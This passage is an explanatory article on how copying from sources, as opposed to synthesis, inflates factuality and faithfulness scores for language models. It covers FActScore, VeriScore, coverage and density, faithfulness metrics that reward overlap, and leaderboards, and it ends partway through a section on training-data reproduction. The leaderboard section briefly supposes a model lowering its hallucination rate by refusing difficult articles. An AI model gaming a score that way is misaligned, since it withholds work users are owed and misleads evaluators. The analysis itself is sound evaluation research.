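# Copying and synthesis in evaluations of factual accuracy

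## What factuality scores count, and how copying can raise them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce more text. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true, so researchers have built evaluations to estimate how much of it is true. Most of these evaluations compare the statements in an output with a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or web search results, and report the share that the collection supports.

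A model can produce a true statement by copying or by synthesis. Copying here means repeating what a source already states, verbatim or reworded, whether the source is a document in the prompt or a page from the training text. Synthesis means combining sources or reasoning from them to compose a statement that no single source contains. Most evaluations do not record which of the two produced a given statement, and it is hard to tell from the statement itself. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorize, point out that a correct answer may come from memory, from reasoning or from a plausible invention that happens to be right. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ considerably in how well they would do with nothing to copy.

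### The claim-checking procedure

The usual procedure has three steps. First, a language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. For example, the sentence "Ilse Marwick was a Norwegian astronomer born in 1871", about an invented person, yields separate claims about her nationality, profession and year of birth. Next, a retrieval program fetches passages that might be relevant to each claim. Finally, a judge, usually another language model, compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable.

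If $n_s$, $n_r$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims, two different scores follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r} \qquad\qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r + n_u}$$

The true rate and precision can differ widely. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory alone, then checked up to ten claims per article. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims (the true rate), refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Precision, which excludes the undecided claims, was about 98%.

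Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its present form in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every atomic claim against English Wikipedia. They had to split sentences into claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been partly wrong. *FActScore* defines factual precision as supported claims divided by all claims, which is the true rate in the formulas above. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. The checking cost four dollars per biography, and the team also built an automatic version.

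In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the aim was to keep the reference current. SAFE also added steps that rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both methods extract everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore keeps only claims about events and states that evidence could settle. When people labeled 320 such claims, they found that search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with the inconclusive cases and uses only two labels.

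A two-sentence answer can easily score 100%, so SAFE and VeriScore also reward quantity. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in a response and $K$ a target number (for VeriScore, the median number of claims across the models under test), recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and the supported share $P$:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A passage lifted from a good source helps with both halves, since it supplies many claims and nearly all of them check out.

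The method is laborious even when automated. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that the average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so checking it takes 23 searches, 23 verification calls and roughly 100 seconds. The method is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with the world, measured in practice against a reference collection. Faithfulness is agreement with the document the system was given. Suppose a local newspaper misprints Marwick's year of birth, 1871, as 1817. A summary that repeats 1817 is faithful but false. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful.

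Models rank differently on grounding answers in a supplied document than on answering factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% from memory.

Text copied from a source is almost by definition faithful to it, so copying raises faithfulness scores, sometimes by more than it should. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) took summaries containing known errors and appended random sentences from the source document, leaving the errors in place. Most of the six automatic metrics gave the padded summaries markedly higher scores, and in many cases the gain was at least as large as the gain from correcting the error. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly for a consistency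 rating produced scores that were much less affected by the padding.

Any score that averages over claims has some of this weakness. A text with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 60%. Adding ten sentences copied from the answer key, one claim each, raises the score to 80%, even though the same four claims are still unsupported.

### From copying to inference

Copying and synthesis are ranges on a scale. Suppose there are two sources on Marwick. A parish history contains the sentence "Ilse Marwick was born in Torvik on 4 March 1871", and an observatory yearbook contains "The Torvik observatory opened on 9 June 1902 under the direction of Ilse Marwick". A model with access to both could write any of the following.

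| Step | What the model writes | What it owes to the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Ilse Marwick was born in Torvik on 4 March 1871. | The words and the fact |
| Restatement | Torvik was Marwick's birthplace; her date of birth was 4 March 1871. | The fact, in new words |
| Joining sources | Marwick came to direct an observatory in the town of her birth. | One fact from each source; neither states the whole |
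| Strict inference | Marwick was 31 when the observatory opened. | Two dates and a subtraction |
| Looser inference | Local ties probably helped Marwick to the directorship. | A hint; the sources do not establish it |

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines a similar scale in logical terms for text with citations. A paraphrased sentence and its cited quotations imply each other. An entailed sentence follows from its quotations but may contain less information. An abstractive sentence may add claims that no quotation supports. The entailed category is wider than synthesis because it also includes sentences that only omit information, such as "Marwick was born in 1871", which follows from the parish history.

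A model can copy a fact without copying the wording of its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their standard example of an arbitrary fact, one with no pattern to learn from other facts, so reasoning can't produce it. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its initial training. They also note that a model that only reproduced an error-free training text would make no errors. So unless a model guesses Marwick's birthday by luck, it can only get the date right by taking it from a source, even if it phrases the sentence differently.

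Measures of shared wording do not capture this. Coverage is the share of an output's words that occur in the source, and density reflects the length of the copied spans. Both would be lower for the second line of the table than for the first, even though the model has contributed no new fact. Hartmann and colleagues accordingly treat memorized text and memorized facts as separate categories. Their example of reasoning has the same structure as the example of Marwick's age. If the training text states that one person is a student of another, and that the other is a professor at a certain university, a capable model can name the student's university even though no document does.

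Synthesis still depends on copied material. Calculating Marwick's age requires two dates. If the model gets each date right 95% of the time, independently, it gets both right only about 90% of the time, before counting any mistakes in the subtraction.

Checking each claim in a text separately is a poor way to catch errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley in which Llama-2-13b-chat merged two men of that name, using the year of birth of a swimmer and the date of death of a man from American football. Wikipedia supports every claim individually, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the person it describes never existed. When Chiang and Lee required all claims about one apparent person to match one real person, human-checked scores for Llama and another open model fell by 8 to 16%.

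The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) reordered the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that each event stayed true but the causes changed. They measured how well automatic checkers told the truthful versions from the rearranged ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.45, and the best checker, GPT-4o-mini given the whole text, got 64.23.

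Well-reasoned synthesis can also lower a score. Song and colleagues examined inconclusive claims and found some where the evidence covered the parts of a claim but not the connection between them. Min and colleagues looked at why their paid checkers disagreed, and in 16% of the cases the claim was highly likely given what was on Wikipedia but wasn't stated there.

### Two systems with the same score

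A little arithmetic shows what a single percentage can hide. Let $c$ be the share of a system's claims that it copied, in wording or in substance. Let $p_{copy}$ be the accuracy of the copied claims and $p_{new}$ the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is

$$A = c \cdot p_{copy} + (1 - c) \cdot p_{new}$$

In a hypothetical comparison, System X copies 90% of its claims, and 95% of its copied claims and 45% of its new ones are correct. System Y copies 20% of its claims, and 95% of its copied claims and 88.75% of its new ones are correct.

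$$A_X = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90$$

$$A_Y = 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.8875 = 0.19 + 0.71 = 0.90$$

Systems X and Y both score 90%. With nothing to copy, $c$ would be zero and $A$ would equal $p_{new}$. If $p_{new}$ did not change, System X would then score 45% and System Y 88.75%.

Knowing $c$ alone would not be enough to determine $p_{new}$, because for a heavy copier the result is very sensitive to $p_{copy}$. If System X's copying accuracy rises from 95% to 100% while its overall score stays at 90%, the implied accuracy of its new claims drops from 45% to zero. The same change lowers System Y's implied accuracy on new claims only from 88.75% to 87.5%. An evaluator who wants $p_{new}$ for a system like X has to measure it directly.

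A system may not copy its sources perfectly. Min and colleagues observe that PerplexityAI should have scored 100% if it had simply copied the right Wikipedia page, but it scored 71.5%. Part of the reason is that it often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and checkers marked more of its claims irrelevant (14.8%) than unsupported (11.1%). In a sample of 30 unsupported claims, five were subjective, often because the system had copied an opinion from Wikipedia and presented it as fact.

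$p_{new}$ may well change if the sources are removed. The new claims that System X makes today are the ones it could not copy. They may be unusually hard, so that 45% understates its accuracy on an ordinary subject. They could just as well be easy connecting remarks, with the difficult dates and names all copied, so that 45% overstates its accuracy. The subjects would probably change too, since those without sources tend to be obscure. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest.

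*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the decline in accuracy over long answers mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which a model runs short of facts it knows well. A system that could no longer rely on copied claims would run short sooner, unless it wrote shorter answers.

For some claims, the condition $c = 0$ is impossible. A biography without copied facts would have to omit the birth date or guess it. In practice, "nothing to copy" means that there is no existing account of the subject, but there are scattered records to build one from.

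### Wikipedia as training text and answer key

The confound is most severe when a model's answers are checked against text it was trained on. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) reviews datasets drawn from Wikipedia and its sister projects, covering their use in initial training, fine-tuning and benchmarks. FActScore uses Wikipedia as its answer key. In the memory test of the FACTS suite, all 2,104 answers must appear in Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues explain that Wikipedia is widely assumed to form a significant part of the training text of all language models, so the test covers facts that a model has probably seen. This is a sensible way to test recall, but it doesn't show how the same model would do on facts that weren't in its training text.

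Suppose Wikipedia gave Marwick's birth year as 1872, but the parish register had the correct year, 1871. Scoring against Wikipedia would reward a model that had memorized the article and penalize one that worked from the register. Such scoring can still reveal when a model misremembers or invents facts, but it is circular to treat agreement with Wikipedia as independent confirmation of a claim that came from Wikipedia.

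The judge's memory of Wikipedia articles can also affect scores. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to state falsehoods and asked it to rate summaries for consistency with the altered text. In about 3% of cases, it preferred a summary that was true in the real world to one that matched the document. With unaltered articles, it made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases.

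The answer key also excludes new synthesis. Wikipedia's no original research policy lets editors reword their sources but forbids them to combine statements from different sources to imply a conclusion that none of them contains. Routine arithmetic is exempt, so an article could give Marwick's age in 1902, but it could not suggest that local ties won her the post unless a published source had already done so. If a model drew a new and correct conclusion of that kind, Wikipedia would usually contain nothing to support it. The claim would then count as a failure in the true rate and be left out of the precision calculation. In the extreme case, if every synthesized claim were unverifiable, a system's precision would depend only on its copied claims.

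Changing the source used to check claims helps less than one might expect. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google and found that the results changed very little. Its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's. Wikipedia does miss some true claims, though. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that three were true.

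Saeed and Razniewski went furthest in separating the two roles. For subjects outside Wikipedia, they checked claims against 133 selected websites, with Wikipedia and its mirrors blocked, and found a true rate of 57.6%. That is lower than the 68.4% for subjects in Wikipedia, but the subjects outside it are also more obscure, and the selected websites may have been in the training text too. They also compare their articles with those of Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, whose wording is much closer to Wikipedia's.

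### When copying is what the reader wants

A system is often right to copy from a reliable source. Someone who asks for Marwick's date of birth wants the date in the register. Hartmann and colleagues consider memorizing facts necessary for answering questions, and note that copyright protects the expression of a fact but not the fact itself. Wikipedia's policy likewise requires editors to summarize what reliable sources state and add nothing beyond it.

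Readers have practical reasons to prefer text that stays close to its sources. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that, for high-stakes questions, they preferred search engines, which show the source itself, to chatbots without citations. In their tests of seven systems, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% as answers moved from quotation towards free composition, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half, and readers took up to three times as long to check a citation.

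System X's 90% is still a fair estimate of the accuracy its readers will get, provided that good sources exist for the subjects it will handle and it can reach them. Its copying becomes a fault only when someone treats the score as evidence of something else, such as how accurate the system would be on subjects nobody has written about yet. A hospital that wants its own leaflets restated correctly could choose X or Y with equal confidence, but a publisher couldn't do the same for articles on people with no existing biography.

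## Experiments where the source text is given to the model

Copying is easiest to measure when the evaluator supplies the source, because a program can then compare the output with it word for word. The standard case is summarization, in which a model receives an article and writes a shorter version. Around 2020, researchers were trying to stop summarizers from adding things that the article did not contain, and some of the methods that seemed to work also made the models copy more. The extra copying alone could raise a model's accuracy score without making it any better at putting an article into new words.

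### Coverage and density

Most studies of this problem use two measures that Max Grusky and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program finds the fragments (runs of one or more words) that the output shares with the source. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, write the measures as follows, where $|A|$ is the number of words in the output and $|f|$ the number of words in a fragment:

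$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Suppose the source is "Ilse Marwick was born in Torvik on 4 March 1871" and the summary is "Marwick was born in Torvik during 1871". Six of the summary's seven words come from the source, in one fragment of five words and another of one. Coverage is 6/7, or 0.86, and density is (25 + 1)/7, or 3.7. Density squares the length of each fragment, so long fragments count for more than they would in a plain average, although papers often describe density as the average length of the copied fragments. If each of the six words had been copied as a separate fragment, density would fall to 0.86 and coverage would stay the same.

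Neither measure depends on whether a sentence is true. "Torvik was born in March 1871" is false but has a coverage of 1.0, because every word in it appears in the source.

High coverage is also normal in human writing. *SCURank* (2026) reports coverage of 0.81 and density of only 2.07 for human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. Most of the words in these summaries come from the articles, but the summaries seldom copy long runs of text.

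### Effective faithfulness

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, developed a way to account for copying when comparing summarizers. They used Gigaword, a collection of about four million news items for which the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence. They chose it over XSum, a more popular collection, because almost 77% of XSum's human-written summaries contained information that was not in the article.

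They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human headline, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate copy of BART on each quarter. BART is a language model with 406 million parameters, which is small by present standards. A fifth copy, trained on all the examples, was the baseline. For each of 200 articles, three annotators judged whether the source supported each model's headline. A model's faithfulness score is the share of its 600 judgments that were favorable.

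The model trained on the least extractive quarter of the data had a coverage of 50.25% and a faithfulness of 71.83%, while the model trained on the most extractive quarter had 86.94% and 89.17%. None of the four models was trained to be faithful, so a line through their scores shows how faithful a summarizer can be just by copying more or less. Ladhak and colleagues use this line as a control. A system's effective faithfulness is its faithfulness score minus the control's score at the same coverage.

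One system they tested was Loss Truncation, a training method that drops the examples a model finds hardest to fit. It beat the baseline by 87.17% to 83.33%, but its coverage was also higher, at 79.55% against 76.12%. The control at a coverage of 79.55% lies between the third and fourth quarters, and a straight line between them gives

$$86.67 + \frac{79.55 - 73.64}{86.94 - 73.64}\times(89.17 - 86.67) \approx 87.78$$

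So Loss Truncation scores about 0.6 points below the control. The table shows the same calculation for the other systems. The DAE-trained model learned only from words that an automatic checker had marked as supported. The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own system, described below.

| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control at the same coverage (%) | Effective faithfulness (points) |
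|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter (least extractive) | 50.25 | 71.83 | | |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 | | |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 | | |
| Fourth quarter (most extractive) | 86.94 | 89.17 | | |
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
| DAE-trained | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.70 | +2.5 |

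A gap of 0.6 points is about four judgments out of 600, so Loss Truncation is roughly level with the control and could well be no worse. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains from recent methods come mainly from extra copying, but the Gigaword results support a narrower claim. Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points over the baseline, while the control rises by only 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and Loss Truncation's. Most of the gain made up for the baseline's shortfall, because the baseline, which was trained on all the data, did worse than the control at the same coverage. The comparison does show that training on a well-chosen part of the data, with no special method, could have matched Loss Truncation.

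The control curve is also steepest at the abstractive end. Faithfulness rises by about 7.4 points for every ten points of coverage between the first and second quarters, but by only 1.9 between the third and fourth. Comparing systems without correcting for coverage is therefore most misleading when they reword heavily.

Rewording itself may not have caused the errors. The headline writers had the whole article, while the model was given one sentence. A headline with low coverage may contain facts from later in the article, and a model trained on many such headlines could learn to add facts it has no source for. In that case, the training data would account for part of the first quarter's low score.

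The selector's results are evidence that a model can reword its source and stay faithful to it. For each article, the selector took the headlines from all four quarter models, used a trained checker to discard those that looked unfaithful, and kept the least extractive of the rest. Its headlines were more faithful than the baseline's, with coverage almost 12 points lower. When human judgments replaced the checker, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of 63.55%. That 98% is an upper bound, because the same judgments were used to pick and score the headlines. Still, for nearly every article, at least one of the four headlines was faithful, and it was often not the one that copied most.

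### Automatic metrics that reward overlap

Having three people judge every headline is slow, so developers usually rely on automatic metrics. Two of the best known in 2022 were FactCC and DAE. FactCC is a classifier trained to tell whether an article supports a sentence. Its developers took the training sentences from articles and altered some by rule to introduce errors. DAE checks each grammatical link between words in a summary against the source.

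Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared FactCC and DAE with existing human ratings of 16 summarization systems on CNN and Daily Mail stories. Both metrics correlated much more strongly with density, a measure of the length of copied spans, than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, and DAE's was 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

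They also tested whether the metrics could tell which of two systems was more faithful. The last column of the table covers only systems that were faithful (above 4.5 out of 5 in human ratings) and relatively abstractive (density below 30).

| Metric | Correct rankings, all pairs (%) | Correct rankings, abstractive and faithful systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3 | 59.2 |
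| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |

Across all pairs, the two trained metrics do fairly well, but density does just as well. In the second group, both trained metrics do worse than chance, which is 50%. The exact percentages are imprecise because sixteen systems make at most 120 pairs, and this group has fewer. But this group mattered most because it included the best systems of the time. The density limit was also generous. A summarizer with a density of 29 would be copying whole sentences, while the human-written summaries in *SCURank* averaged about 2.

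Durmus and colleagues used adversarial training to make a metric rely less on a summary's density. They took a classifier like FactCC and added a second component to predict density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. They then reversed this component's training signal, so that the representation became less useful for predicting density while the classifier still had to detect errors. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28. Its accuracy in the difficult group rose to 59.2%, compared with 27.7% for the same model without the second component. This is a large gain from one change, but the metric is still a poor guide because it is wrong on about four in ten comparisons.

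The problem also appeared in chatbot replies that were supposed to draw on a Wikipedia passage. Durmus and colleagues found that coverage and density each matched human judgments of support better than two trained metrics did. The problem persisted after FactCC, as Ramprasad and Wallace showed in 2024 with padded summaries.

A developer who uses such a metric to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that copies more. Over several rounds of selection, the scores could rise without the model's rewording becoming any more reliable.

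### Whether stronger models still gain from copying

By 2024, the link between rewording and error had weakened in the best models. For *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had nine models summarize 225 texts, ranging from news stories to meeting transcripts. They chose texts on which an automatic check suggested that at least one model had made a mistake. Annotators checked the summaries sentence by sentence. Lee and colleagues measured abstractiveness as the average share of single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences that did not come from the source.

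For two small older models, BART and Flan-T5, the correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness was −0.24, so summaries with more new wording tended to contain somewhat more errors. For four open-weight language models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, the correlation was −0.14. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, it was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the −0.24 correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in faithfulness.

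These last three models averaged between 96.2% and 97.4% on faithfulness, which leaves little variation for abstractiveness to explain. The annotators also saw a language model's verdict and its reasons before giving their own. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.28 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it may have led them to miss errors that the model missed. They did overrule the model on 19% of the sentences it flagged as wrong.

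In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues took 25 booking conversations and blanked out some of the details that a summary would normally copy, such as names, times and phone numbers. Faithfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points in the six models they tested. They attribute the drop to models filling the gaps with details that were wrong or absent from the text.

More recent work still finds a benefit from encouraging models to copy. *BLooP* (2026) describes a training-free method that steers a model towards pairs of adjacent words from the source as it writes. Human judges found the resulting summaries more faithful and no harder to read. Scores on automatic metrics also improved, but this is weaker evidence given what Durmus and colleagues found.

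The method also reduced new wording. Human summarizers sometimes use words that are not in the article. Llama produced 4.0% of those words without the method and 2.0% with it, and for two-word phrases the figure fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. *BLooP* calls the reduction in abstractiveness modest, which is true in absolute terms, but Llama lost roughly half of its already small overlap with human rewording.

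Smaller models also seem to copy more to begin with. *SCURank* found that smaller models trained on summaries written by large language models produced summaries with higher coverage and density than those of the large models or of people. The gap narrowed when the training summaries came from a more varied set of models.

These results suggest that copying makes up for mistakes in rewording, which some models make more often than others. BART made many such mistakes and gained a good deal from copying. There was less to gain for GPT-4 Turbo, which made few. Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo and can probably reword a short news story accurately, but they may make more mistakes with long or technical documents.

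### Training a model to copy on purpose

Long and colleagues treated copying as a remedy for a failure in systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Such a system can ignore the document in favor of parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can state from its weights alone. In a medical setting, for example, the model may repeat something it learned in training even though the leaflet it was given contradicts it.

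The first analysis used RAGTruth, an existing collection in which people had marked the unsupported words in six models' answers to 839 questions. Models whose answers had higher coverage and density tended to have fewer marked words. This is weaker evidence than the experiments that followed, because it compares only six models, which also differ in many other ways.

The first experiments changed only the instructions. With one set of prompts, the model picked relevant sentences from the document and put them in order. A variant also let it write short transitions between them. In a third version, the model repeatedly revised its answer using feedback from a reviewer model, until enough of its text was copied from the document.

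All three usually raised scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness, AlignScore and MiniCheck. With Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the average rose from 77% for ordinary answers with citations to 91% for copied sentences in a new order. But these measures are not very trustworthy. Lee and colleagues compared them with human judgments in nine domains and found correlations from 0.09 to 0.38 for AlignScore and from −0.10 to 0.69 for MiniCheck.

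Long and colleagues also had a language model compare answers in pairs, looking for two kinds of hallucination that they call "twist" and "causal", and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. With Llama 3.1 8B and with DeepSeek-V3, answers made of copied sentences joined by transitions were rated below both kinds of ordinary answer, even though AlignScore and MiniCheck scored them higher on average. A transition of only a few words can state a false connection between two accurate sentences. Chiang and Lee found the same sort of fault in biographies in which every claim was true.

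Long and colleagues then generated six answers to each of 365 questions, three by ordinary prompting and three by copying. They filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, ranked those that remained, and trained small models to prefer the best copied answer. They call the result CopyPasteLLM.

The main test was FaithEval, in which the passages contradict common knowledge and the correct answers are the ones in the passage. The version of the method built on Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples, scored 80.2%, and GPT-4o's reported score is 47.5%. A high score means that a model gives the passage's answer even when it is false, so faithfulness in this test is the opposite of factuality.

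Two features of the training make it hard to attribute the whole gain to copying. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself, though the test used different questions. Where the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copied response and wrong answers to the other copied responses. The model therefore learned to choose the passage's answer as well as to quote the passage.

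Results on ConFiQA, which supplied no training questions, are better evidence that the effect generalizes. On its three sets of altered passages, CopyPasteLLM scored 83.6%, 80.9% and 86.8%, compared with 74.4%, 75.5% and 81.4% for the best competing method not trained on ConFiQA. On the two harder sets with unaltered passages, training also raised average accuracy across three base models from 84.5% to 94.4%.

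Long and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity with and without a passage. They infer that training mainly reduced the model's confidence in its parametric knowledge and left its handling of the passage largely unchanged. If that is right, CopyPasteLLM improved by relying more on its source, which does not help when no source is given.

### What rewording costs when the evidence stays the same

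Comparing different models always leaves some doubt about whether copying or general ability explains the result. Worledge and colleagues avoided much of this doubt by having one model, GPT-4, write several versions of the same answer. For each of 480 questions, they gave GPT-4 relevant extracts and told it to answer in word-for-word quotations as far as possible. About 82% of the words in these answers were inside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer as a paraphrase, as a concise version entailed by the quotations, and as a free version that could add information. The list of extracts itself was the fifth, fully extractive version.

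In all five versions, between 95% and 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell gradually as the wording became freer. It dropped sharply in the free version, as expected, because the model had been told to add things.

Two other systems did much worse. When GPT-4 answered without any extracts and a separate tool looked for citations afterwards, only 43.4% of sentences were fully supported. For Google's Gemini, as of August and September 2024, the figure was 15.0%. An unsupported sentence isn't necessarily false, since the tool may have failed to find a good source, and a citation doesn't necessarily show what the model used. Still, sentences were far more often supported when the model reworded chosen quotations than when it wrote first and support was sought later.

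The experiment also shows where synthesis is useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted reply gave the films' and directors' nationalities in four quotations and left the reader to draw the conclusion. The paraphrase gave the same information in other words. Only the concise version answered that they did not, since one director was Argentine and the other British.

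Annotators' ratings followed the same pattern. On medical questions and questions that required combining sources, they rated paraphrased replies no more useful than quoted ones. Replies became more useful only when GPT-4 could condense and infer. Readers also took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one.

### How leaderboards treat answers that only quote

Public leaderboards generally report an error rate but not how much each model copied. One of the best known comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents. Vectara has asked models to summarize articles since 2023 and uses a classifier called HHEM to decide which summaries contain hallucinations. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the original version drew its articles from sources such as CNN, the BBC and Wikipedia and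 had covered more than 130 models.

Vectara knew from early on that a program could get a perfect score on the *hallucination leaderboard* by merely copying and pasting from the article. It answered "Absolutely" to a question about this in the leaderboard's question-and-answer list, from around November 2023.

By late 2025, the top models had similar scores, and Vectara introduced a harder version with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara prompts models to use only the passage, make no inferences, and keep the summary under 20% of the original length.

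The length limit stops a model from returning the whole article, but it still allows up to 200 words of direct quotation from a 1,000-word article. The instructions also ban inference, which rules out synthesis. If the Marwick sources were the passage, "Marwick was 31 when the observatory opened" would break the rules even though it is correct and well supported.

Some of the most capable models did badly on the new version. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The stronger models may have invented more. They may also have reworded and inferred more, and HHEM may have counted some legitimate conclusions as hallucinations. Like FactCC, HHEM is a trained classifier, and any bias towards overlap with the source would favor models that stay close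 to the text.

FACTS Grounding, the Google DeepMind test that supplies the grounding scores in the FACTS suite, partly guards against copying. Its judges first disqualify answers that don't address the user's request, then check whether the document supports the remaining answers. A model therefore can't earn credit by quoting something accurate but irrelevant. However, a quotation that addresses the request passes both checks and earns as much credit as a correct synthesis of the whole document.

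Vectara reports how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, because a model could otherwise lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. Vectara could just as easily add coverage and density, which require only the articles and the summaries. The leaderboard includes dozens of models, so readers could then fit a curve like the one Ladhak and colleagues drew and see whether Flash-Lite's 3.3% hallucination rate is low for a model that copies as much as it does.

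## How much model output repeats existing text

When a chatbot isn't summarizing, its prompt usually contains no document, so anything it copies comes from its training text, which may contain trillions of words. Researchers therefore search for the chatbot's sentences in that training text, if the developer has published it, or in a large copy of the web.

### Matching output against a corpus

A program first indexes the corpus (the text it will search) so that it can look up any run of words in milliseconds. For each position in the output, it then finds the longest run starting there that also occurs in the corpus. The researcher ignores matches below a chosen minimum length and reports the share of the output that the remaining matches cover.

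The minimum match length can determine how much text counts as repeated. Suppose a model writes "Marwick was one of the first women to direct an observatory in northern Europe", and the longest matches in the corpus are "was one of the first women to direct" and "an observatory in northern Europe". With a minimum of five words, 13 of the 14 words (93%) count as repeated. With a minimum of eight, the share is 57%, and with nine it is zero.

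Both matches may come from text that has nothing to do with Marwick. Biographers have written "was one of the first women to" about many women, and with a low minimum match length, every such stock phrase counts as repetition. Quotations also raise the share of repeated text, because a news article must repeat a minister's words to quote them correctly.

The measured effect of training a model to copy less can depend heavily on the length of the word sequences counted. *ParaPO* (2025) presents a method for training models to reproduce less of their training text. It reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, the method reduced overlap measured in 11-word sequences from 16.8% to 12.3% but hardly changed overlap in 5-word sequences.

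### Ordinary requests to chatbots

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) published the most detailed study of everyday use, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave 3,696 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The prompts covered 15 tasks across three types of writing: creative (such as stories and satire), argumentative (such as reviews and essays), and expository (such as news, tutorials, explanations and encyclopedia articles).

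The companies do not disclose their training text, so Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web pages collected up to March 2022. They counted a character as repeated if it belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that appears word for word on the web, excluding anything the model could have taken from the prompt. The longer match in the Marwick sentence has 36 characters, so it would not count. The search misses private and more recent training text, so the results are underestimates.

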